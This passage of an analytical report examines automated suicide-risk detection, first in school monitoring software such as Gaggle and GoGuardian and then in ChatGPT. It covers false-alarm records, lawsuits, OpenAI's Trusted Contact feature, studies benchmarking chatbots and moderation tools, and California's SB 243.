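The companies do not publish their false-alarm rates, so outsiders depend on districts that keep their own records. The table gives figures for Gaggle from Bryan and Lurye's investigation and from a later Associated Press analysis, *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025).

| District | Period | Alerts | What the records add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 incidents | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
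| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 students flagged | About 10% of enrolment |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 for suicide, 168 for harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases |

Of the first 188 Gaggle alerts in the Lawrence school district, about 95% were in the category "Questionable Content" and only nine were in the most urgent category, which covers warning signs of suicide and violence, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. The district's leader apologised to staff and said that the number of alerts had cut into their personal time. More than 200 false alarms came from homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health", and the principal's office called in a photography class over suspected nudity,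 but there was none. The district later adjusted the settings.

More than a third of the Lawrence alerts merited attention, even though most alarms tend to be false when the condition is rare. Gaggle's reviewers had presumably already dismissed many of the software's flags, which would raise that share, but nobody outside the company knows how many. The Lawrence figure also covers alerts about nudity, drugs and violence, and school officials rather than clinicians decided which alerts were nonissues, so it does not measure the precision of suicide detection.

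The counts from different districts are hard to compare. Vancouver's software flagged more than four times as many students in one year as the number of alerts Polk County's school safety program received in four years, although Polk has more than 100,000 students and Vancouver about 22,000. The Polk figure probably includes only alerts that reached safety officers. About one in seven of those led to a case under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets authorities hold someone for a mental health examination against their will. That could mean the alerts were unusually accurate or that officers were quick to use the law. The records do not include the examination results.

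### The documents Vancouver released by mistake

Bryan and Lurye asked Vancouver's school district for records of the kinds of content Gaggle flagged. The district sent links to screenshots, without realising that anyone with a link could open them. The reporters received almost 3,500 documents with the students' names still on them. Gaggle had flagged more than 1,000 of them for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence.

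The documents included poems, college essays and role-play with AI chatbots. Students had written about depression, addiction and eating disorders. One had asked a search engine why her boyfriend hit her, and a gay teenager had described homophobic parents in an online diary. The district apologised.

Gaggle then changed its system to require a Gaggle account to open a screenshot more than 72 hours after the alert. Until then, the link still works without a login. The company says emergency contacts often receive alerts on their phones late at night and have to be able to respond quickly. Having each contact sign in once on their phone would protect the screenshots with little delay, but a contact who had forgotten the password could lose critical time.

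Scanning reduces pupils' privacy even when every alert is correct. The software takes screenshots of the most sensitive things pupils write and stores them together outside the pupils' accounts, labelled with their names. Deleting the original document does not necessarily delete the screenshot.

### Does monitoring prevent suicide?

RAND, an American research institute, published the most thorough independent study in December 2023 and summarised it in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). The researchers reviewed the existing evidence and interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others. They called the study preliminary, and its design did not allow them to measure whether monitoring saves lives.

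The RAND researchers explained in Time that no study had followed up flagged students to find out whether they were at risk, or counted the at-risk students the software missed. They also said nobody had systematically recorded what schools and police did after an alert, or whether the student got any care. In January 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics still found too little data to judge how well these tools identify students at risk.

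The main quantitative evidence in favour is a 2025 preprint, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*. It uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in youth suicide rates in 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon with the change in 1,236 other counties. The difference between those changes is Beacon's effect if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Rates were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for population and region.

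There are several reasons to doubt that Beacon caused such a large drop. If half of a county's young people attended schools that used Beacon, the software would have had to cut the suicide rate among them by about 53% to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. Districts that could buy the software and keep using it through the pandemic may also have had more counsellors or reopened sooner. Suicide among young people is rare, so with only 65 counties, a few deaths more or fewer could noticeably change the result.

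The study also seems not to be independent, since GoGuardian (2025) writes in its announcement, "We analyzed county-level youth suicide data". Both the preprint and the announcement say that causal inferences are limited. The claim relayed by The Pitch, that counties using the software have 26% lower youth suicide rates, lacks this caveat.

GoGuardian also credits its software with a fall in student suicides in Neosho, Missouri, from an average of two a year to none. If the rate had stayed at two a year, a year without a death would happen by chance about 14% of the time (e⁻²), so several in a row would be unlikely. But the fall could have other causes, because a district that has just lost several students usually does more than buy software, and an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a better one anyway.

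A district could learn more by recording what a counsellor found after each alert, which would at least give the software's precision, the share of alerts that were correct. The California School Boards Association's *New research explores the use of AI tools* lists tracking student outcomes among RAND's recommendations. To measure prevention, a large state could introduce the software in randomly chosen districts first and compare hospital visits for self-harm, which are much more common than deaths.

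### Pupils whom staff reached

The strongest evidence that monitoring can help comes from individual cases. CIRICS's *Spying on students to prevent suicide*, a summary of a New York Times report, describes a student in Neosho named Madi who texted a friend one night that she intended to end her life. The alert went to the school's head counsellor, who passed it to the police. By the time an officer and her mother reached her, she had made an attempt, and they rushed her to hospital. Her family had been asleep, and her mother had not known the school was monitoring the laptop.

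In Seguin, Texas, Gaggle's staff alerted the school to a student who was writing about suicide in a Google Doc. According to The Texas Tribune's *More Texas schools are investing in online student surveillance* (2022), the superintendent said the school could not have stepped in without the software. School staff also told the RAND team of students at imminent risk whom their other programmes would probably have missed. Lawrence officials say the technology detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

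Some staff defend the false alarms too. A counsellor quoted in The Bulletin's *Computer programs monitor students’ every word in the name of safety* checked on a student who had searched for "how to die" and found the student was in no danger. She still valued the program because it had let her intervene in other cases. A Vancouver counsellor said an alert gave her a reason to meet students she did not know.

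Those conversations take time. Bryan and Lurye found that Vancouver was paying Gaggle $328,036 over three years, about the cost of one extra counsellor. That is roughly $5 per student per year. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, argues that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors to act on them. The software is most useful where staff can respond but don't know which students to see.

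### Disclosure, silence and the police

An alert can reveal to a family or school something the pupil was not ready to share. At least six students in the Vancouver documents were potentially outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. Another student wrote something private for an assignment that a teacher had promised to keep confidential without knowing that the school was trying out Gaggle. Most Durham staff surveyed found the software helpful, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it.

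Students who know they are monitored may stop writing or looking for help. One Owasso student stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. The Federation of American Scientists cites polling by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, in which 61% of students with learning disabilities said they held back what they really thought. Such caution would also make the software less effective over time. A Vancouver counsellor called Gaggle good at catching suicide and self-harm, but said students find ways around it once they know it is flagging them.

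Schools could avoid that problem by keeping the monitoring secret, but this would deceive pupils and prevent them from knowingly using it to reach staff. A middle-school student near Seattle, who was potentially being trafficked, typed messages on a school device because they knew a staff member would read them.

Monitoring also affects some pupils more than others, because those who have no computer of their own do all their writing on a monitored one. The RAND researchers also report that the programs have flagged searches about race and sexuality, including ones about Malcolm X and the Gay Men's Chorus of Washington.

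Some alerts lead to punishment. A teacher told the RAND team that a school had suspended a student with a mental health problem instead of sending them to a counsellor. In Minneapolis, a student wrote in an assignment about a past suicide attempt and a song that had helped him cope. Gaggle flagged the assignment, and the details reached district security, according to The Guardian's *A boy wrote about his suicide attempt* (2021). Like the forum posts labelled "attempt", the assignment described a past event, and it was also about his recovery.

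Many schools automatically forward suicide alerts to the police at weekends and on holidays, when no staff are on duty. A family in Connecticut missed a phone call around midnight, and fifteen minutes later three officers were at the door asking to see their 17-year-old daughter. Schools do not publish how often such wellness checks find a child in danger.

The same software also flags threats of violence, and students flagged for these can face harsher consequences. In 2023 Tennessee police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke in a school chat. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished the incident had been "a teachable moment". But Gaggle cannot control how schools use its alerts, and Tennessee law requires schools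 to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately.

### Student records and parental consent

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the main federal law on school records, generally requires a parent's written consent before a school discloses identifiable records, or the student's own consent from the age of 18. But it lets schools share information with contractors who do work that school staff would otherwise do, which is how districts can give monitoring companies access without asking each family. Another exception allows disclosure to police or doctors in a health or safety emergency. Education Week (2021) reported that it was unclear how FERPA applies to the information monitoring software collects. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that individuals cannot sue under FERPA.

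Districts sometimes cite the Children's Internet Protection Act to justify monitoring. The act requires schools that receive certain federal internet subsidies to block harmful material and monitor minors' online activity. It explicitly does not require them to track the internet use of identifiable people, so scanning named pupils' documents for suicidal thoughts goes beyond what the law requires. Another federal law requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data online from children under 13, but Federal Trade Commission guidance lets schools consent for parents when the purpose is educational.

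Parents usually learn about the monitoring from a yearly technology agreement, and many districts make consent a condition of using a school device. A family that refuses must supply its own computer, which is not always allowed. An Owasso father who asked whether his daughter could bring her own laptop was told no. Marana lets students decline the laptop but requires them to open a school-managed Google account.

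Students have few rights under the records laws, so they have turned to the Constitution. After the Marana school suspended the boy who drafted the email, his family sued. The case was before a state trial court in September 2026. Dunn thinks the boy has a strong case, because the Supreme Court held in *Mahanoy v. B.L.* (2021) that schools have only limited power to punish what students say off campus. The district can answer that it warns students that it scans their email, and that the same ruling left schools some room to act on threats. Even a clear win for the boy might limit only punishment, leaving schools free to scan for suicidal thoughts and call a parent.

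Nine current and former students, some of them journalists and artists, sued the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, in August 2025, alleging that its surveillance violated their privacy and press freedom. Administrators had agreed to exempt student journalists, but the students say the district never honoured the exemption. By October the district had stopped using Gaggle, and its superintendent told The Lawrence Times that a similar tool had replaced it. Student journalists then asked for records about the switch and waited months. Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that a federal judge ordered the district in summer 2026 to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees for violating the state's open records law. The order did not settle whether the monitoring was constitutional, and a jury trial is set for January 2027.

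## ChatGPT: detecting suicidal ideation in private conversations

Some of the writing that Gaggle flagged in Vancouver was pupils' role-play with AI chatbots. A company that runs a chatbot can see such conversations without monitoring software, because every message passes through its computers. OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user may be suicidal. People tell ChatGPT things they may have told nobody else, whereas Facebook's system mostly scans what people have chosen to show their friends.

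### How OpenAI counts users at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15% estimate to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users and got 1.35 million people, which excludes anyone who only hints at suicidal thoughts.

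To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides ("taxonomies") to what such conversations look like and asked outside clinicians to review them. An automated system then flagged users' conversations that matched. In a footnote, OpenAI accepts that the system must raise some false alarms to find a useful share of the true cases, and compares the system to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

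OpenAI gives neither the precision nor the recall of this system, and does not say whether it corrected the 0.15% figure for errors. If 0.15% is the share of users the system flagged, a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would account for two-thirds of it, or 900,000 of the 1.35 million people. Missed cases would have the opposite effect, lowering the estimate. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

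The error rates OpenAI does report are for ChatGPT's replies. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found that 91% of the updated GPT-5's replies met OpenAI's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. The company chose conversations likely to cause failures, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. It estimates that substandard replies fell by 65% in real traffic.

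Clinicians who rated replies as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If two clinicians each rated three-quarters of the replies as desirable at random, they would still agree on about 63%. The 91% therefore measures how well the replies fit OpenAI's own guides, on a question where experts often disagree.

### What ChatGPT does after a detection

ChatGPT itself responds first. OpenAI trains it to acknowledge the person's feelings, refuse to give instructions for self-harm and point to a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. Separate classifiers block replies that break the rules. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) admitted two weaknesses. The classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a reply was and let it through. The effect of the model's training could also weaken over a long conversation,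 so that ChatGPT might suggest a hotline early on and, many messages later, give an answer it should have refused.

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI began sending some ChatGPT conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which applies the safety rules more consistently. In May 2026 OpenAI announced "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about worrying things a user said earlier, so that ChatGPT can consider them in a later conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies in difficult tests about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

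The summaries also create a written record that a named account holder may be suicidal. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes.

The other response involves people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional alert, launched in May 2026, that works as follows:

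1. An adult user names another adult in the settings. That person must accept within a week.
2. Automated systems flag a conversation that suggests a serious risk of self-harm.
3. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app. It explains that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but includes nothing the user wrote.

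Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's already received similar alerts.

The design avoids the main faults of Samaritans Radar because users choose who hears about them and know that an alert may follow. The warning in step 3 gives the person a chance to speak to the contact first. It could also lead someone who does not want help to stop writing.

Human review would be hard to extend to everyone. OpenAI would need about 2,800 full-time reviewers to spend five minutes on each of 1.35 million people a week. A strict threshold and an opt-in feature keep the number of cases low enough for a small team to review.

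OpenAI does not involve the police in the way Meta does. In August 2025 it said that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private, though it may refer threats against other people.

### Looking for Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact, ChatGPT's optional alert, helps only people who know about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Rhitu Chatterjee tried to find out how users learn about it. ChatGPT had never mentioned it to her, her editor or several other users she asked.

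Her colleague Megan Lim then opened a new account, and the sign-up process did not mention the feature either. When Lim asked the chatbot about it by voice, it replied that she might be thinking of a different app. It did not confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee insisted, and then said users had to find it in the settings themselves.

OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work with voice conversations. In typed conversations, ChatGPT may suggest setting it up when a user seems to be struggling with suicidal thoughts, which is a poor time to choose a contact, send an invitation and wait for an answer. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

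### Flags and grades

OpenAI also offers developers a free moderation tool that returns scores for several kinds of harmful content, including self-harm and the intention to self-harm. *Beyond the Flag* (September 2026) tested how well those scores reflect clinical severity, using the 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch that a single psychiatrist had labelled. The severity levels have the same four names as in the 2024 contest, but "attempt" here also covers people who appear to be in immediate danger.

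The researchers used cut-off points to convert the tool's scores into levels. They also gave nine LLMs a prompt containing the psychiatrist's definition of each level. The table includes a program that labels every post "attempt". High-risk F1 is calculated with "behavior" and "attempt" merged into one category and the other two levels merged into a second.

| System | High-risk F1 | Macro F1, four levels | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
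|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation tool | 0.860 | 0.395 | 0.604 |
| Word counts, trained on the posts | 0.858 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, psychiatrist's prompt | 0.836 | 0.562 | 0.696 |
| GPT-5.5, psychiatrist's prompt | 0.789 | 0.505 | 0.631 |
| Claude Fable 5, psychiatrist's prompt | 0.773 | 0.520 | 0.656 |
| Label everything "attempt" | 0.787 | 0.146 | 0 |

Macro F1 treats all mistakes alike. Calling an "ideation" post "behavior" costs as much as calling it "attempt", although the second mistake is worse. Quadratic-weighted kappa takes the order of the levels into account:

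κ = 1 − (Σ (*i* − *j*)² × *O*ᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ (*i* − *j*)² × *E*ᵢⱼ)

Here *i* is the psychiatrist's level and *j* is the system's, each numbered from 1 to 4. *O*ᵢⱼ is the number of posts with that pair of levels, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected if the system had assigned the same labels at random. The penalty is 1 point for a mistake of one level, 4 points for two levels and 9 points for three.

Suppose two systems each mislabel 30 of 100 posts, and random labelling would receive 300 penalty points. If the first system's mistakes are all off by one level, they total 30 points and its kappa is 0.90, whereas if the second system's are all off by two levels, they total 120 points and its kappa is 0.60.

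The moderation tool mainly erred by labelling too many posts "attempt", including 69 of the 123 "behavior" posts and 21 of the 54 "ideation" posts. A service that used it for grading would treat many people with passive thoughts of death as emergencies. Every LLM that used the psychiatrist's prompt had a higher macro F1 than the tool. The difference in kappa is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals of the tool (0.540 to 0.657) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.635 to 0.748) overlap.

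The free tool outperformed every LLM on the simpler split between high and low risk. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored about the same as labelling every post "attempt", probably because they rated many serious posts too low. A service that mainly wants to avoid missing someone in danger might therefore prefer the tool, while one that wants to match its response to the person's condition would prefer the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 costs about $1 per 1,000 posts.

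Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason step by step lowered its macro F1 on these posts to 0.435. But the same instruction improved its accuracy on a second set of 405 short statements written by a clinician.

The study has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote the definitions and the prompt, so the LLMs were instructed by the person whose judgements they had to match. He wrote the prompt before labelling anything, so he could not fit it to his labels, but it still reflects his view of where one level ends and the next begins. The researchers never tested the same LLMs with a bare prompt without definitions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the psychiatrist's wording and how much from using an LLM at all.

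All the posts came from a suicide-support forum, so 0.860 does not show how well the tool finds suicidal messages among ordinary ones. On the clinician's 405 statements, which included sentences unrelated to suicide, the tool's high-risk F1 fell to between 0.40 and 0.43. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Wondi AI, a company in the field. The results are also weak evidence about ChatGPT's own monitoring, which may use different classifiers and can draw on a whole conversation.

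### Recognising distress without referring people to help

A chatbot can recognise that someone is suicidal and still reply poorly. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October, reports on research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. The research appears to be *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), published the same month.

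The team, from the data company Scale AI, had clinicians and crisis counsellors write 718 conversations from the point of view of a person in distress. Each conversation has its own list of about ten things that a good reply should do, each weighted from 1 to 20. A reply's score is the share of the total weight that it earns. For example, a reply that meets items weighted 20 and 10 but misses one weighted 15 scores 30 out of 45, or 67%. Three LLMs judge whether the reply meets each item, and the majority decides. On a sample of 75 conversations, their agreement with individual clinicians had a kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.64 between clinicians.

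The best of the 25 models scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. The models rarely moralised or gave harmful replies, but they were much weaker at calming the person down (median 46%) and pointing to suitable help (median 70%). In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model met every item about recognising the crisis, it missed at least one item about getting help.

That figure sounds worse than it is because it counts a model as failing if it mentions a hotline but omits another step the clinician wanted. In 18% of all the failures, or about 6% of the conversations in which the model had recognised the crisis, the final reply offered no route to human help. That rate is still serious for a service with more than a million such users a week.

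Rein and colleagues sent the conversations to the models directly, so the test leaves out anything a finished product adds, such as the helpline message that ChatGPT displays. An LLM drafted the lists of items, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of them and added 1,731 of their own. The top three places went to Muse models made by Meta, which bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025. A different panel of LLM judges produced almost the same ranking, which is evidence against favouritism.

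*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLMs on posts about suicide and self-harm, with and without a label identifying them as such. The label made the models more likely to engage but did not reliably make their replies safer, and sometimes made them riskier. A response protocol written by clinicians consistently reduced the risk, and the models also refused less often. Accurate detection is therefore of limited use unless the chatbot has also learned how to respond.

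Other tests had similar results. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a study in which general chatbots failed to refer simulated teenagers to suitable help in about a quarter of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading chatbots are getting better at detecting overt suicidal intent but still struggle with subtle cues over longer periods.

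Anthropic and Google handle replies in broadly the same way as OpenAI. According to Northeastern Global News, Anthropic says it has trained Claude to handle such conversations with care and connects users with crisis resources where appropriate. Google has made similar statements about its own work. The article also describes a test in which recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all failed on 81% of sensitive mental health questions.

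Such percentages depend heavily on what counts as failure. On DistressBench, the median model scored 71.4% of the available weight but met every item in only 2.3% of conversations. Google's Gemini gives outside developers broad safety categories, while OpenAI's moderation tool gives them numerical scores, and neither is designed to grade suicide risk.

### What a conversation gives away

Detecting suicidal ideation requires a company to analyse conversations that reveal much more than suicidal thoughts. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a user's background an LLM could infer from one conversation.

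Claude played 240 people, each based on a profile from a national American health survey, in conversations with GPT-5.4 about feeling low. Its instructions were to keep personal details private by default. GPT-5.4 then read each conversation without seeing the profile and tried to infer 21 facts, such as the person's age, job and history of counselling, with up to three guesses for each.

On average, it found evidence about 9 of the 21 facts (43%). Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Multiplying these gives the share of each profile that it recovered:

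- First guess: 0.43 × 0.765 = 33%
- Any of three guesses: 0.43 × 0.943 = 41%

GPT-5.4 correctly inferred at least one of six sensitive facts about the person's mental health in 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six in 108. People in serious distress revealed no more than people in mild distress, and people revealed only slightly more in longer conversations than in short ones.

GPT-5.4's first guesses are better evidence than the figure of 239, which allows three guesses per fact. One of the six facts has only three possible values, so three guesses are bound to include the right one. The same is true of two others, which are yes-or-no questions about counselling. The model found evidence about the person's mental health conditions in 234 conversations, and its first guess was right in 95% of them.

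The conversations also differ from transcripts of real counselling sessions. Wang and colleagues found that both revealed about nine facts, but often different ones. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 found evidence about four of these facts.

| Fact | Generated conversations | Real counselling sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 98% | 58% |
| Level of depression | 86% | 27% |
| Age | 47% | 88% |
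| Sex | 25% | 86% |

The experiment therefore probably overstates how much people reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal about who they are. Someone with access to a real conversation might learn fewer diagnoses but identify the person more easily.

Suicidal ideation was not among the 21 facts, and the study did not test any company's monitoring. It does show that, as with hospital notes, removing a name leaves much of the person's profile available to anyone who can read the text, including reviewers, contractors and hackers.

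### California's Senate Bill 243

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 243 has required companies that operate companion chatbots to look for suicidal ideation and to have a protocol for responding to users who express it, which includes referring them to crisis services. From 1 July 2027, the companies must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they referred users to crisis services, how they detect and respond to suicidal ideation, and how they stop their chatbots from discussing suicide with users in harmful ways.

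Under the enacted text in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the reports must not contain personal information about users, and the office must publish the data on its website. People injured by a violation can sue. It is debatable whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot.

The law also requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it sets no minimum accuracy and does not require them to distinguish levels of severity. A company could argue that a moderation tool with a high-risk F1 of 0.860 is evidence-based. *Beyond the Flag* argues that a proportionate response requires graded severity.

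Referral counts will be difficult to interpret. A company whose detector raises many false alarms will report more referrals than one with a precise detector, and a low count could mean that few users were suicidal or that the software missed them. Reporting precision and recall on a common set of test conversations would be more informative, and DistressBench shows that such a set can be built.

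Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that companies may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive mental health information to comply with these laws, which could conflict with their privacy obligations. The rule against including personal information in reports keeps it off the state's website but does not limit what the company stores.

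### Privacy or an alert

The case for alerting somebody is strongest when the user has confided only in a chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her parents found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations in which she had confided in ChatGPT. She had not told them, her best friend or her therapist how bad things were.

ChatGPT had recommended the 988 helpline, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, told NPR that she believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Reiley and her husband decided not to sue, and she campaigns for the industry to change.

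Other families have sued or testified before Congress. Axios reports that OpenAI, Google and others face lawsuits over people who killed themselves after discussing suicide with a chatbot, and that Florida has sued OpenAI. Matthew Raine, whose teenage son Adam died, told a US Senate hearing in September 2025, "we believe that Adam's death was avoidable" (Harvard Gazette, *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling*, 2025).

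There is also a strong case for privacy, including for some of the same people. Many confide in a chatbot because they expect the conversation to stay private. As with school monitoring, some will stop if they learn that it might not. Research cited by Wang and colleagues suggests that users may wrongly assume these conversations have the same legal protection as those with a therapist. Therapists can also break confidentiality when a patient is in serious danger, but they can ask questions first and have usually explained the rule at the start.

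People who have lived with suicidal thoughts seem to favour an alert that they control. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that members of its peer support groups had asked for a way to name a trusted person while they were thinking clearly. But these members already had some experience of asking others for help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, said that seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden, and she doubted that a chatbot could persuade them to reach out. Rottenberg, who had hidden her state of mind from everyone close to her, might never have named a contact.

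Alerting relatives without asking would reach such people, but would have the same drawbacks as Meta's alerts to parents. Clinicians also do not consider a message to a friend sufficient. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need to reach someone trained to assess suicide risk, which chatbots do not arrange.

Wilcox would prefer to offer Trusted Contact to all users before an emergency. OpenAI could ask everyone to name a contact at sign-up, as a doctor's surgery does, and let them decline. More people would then have someone an alert could reach, without OpenAI having to read more of their conversations than it does now.
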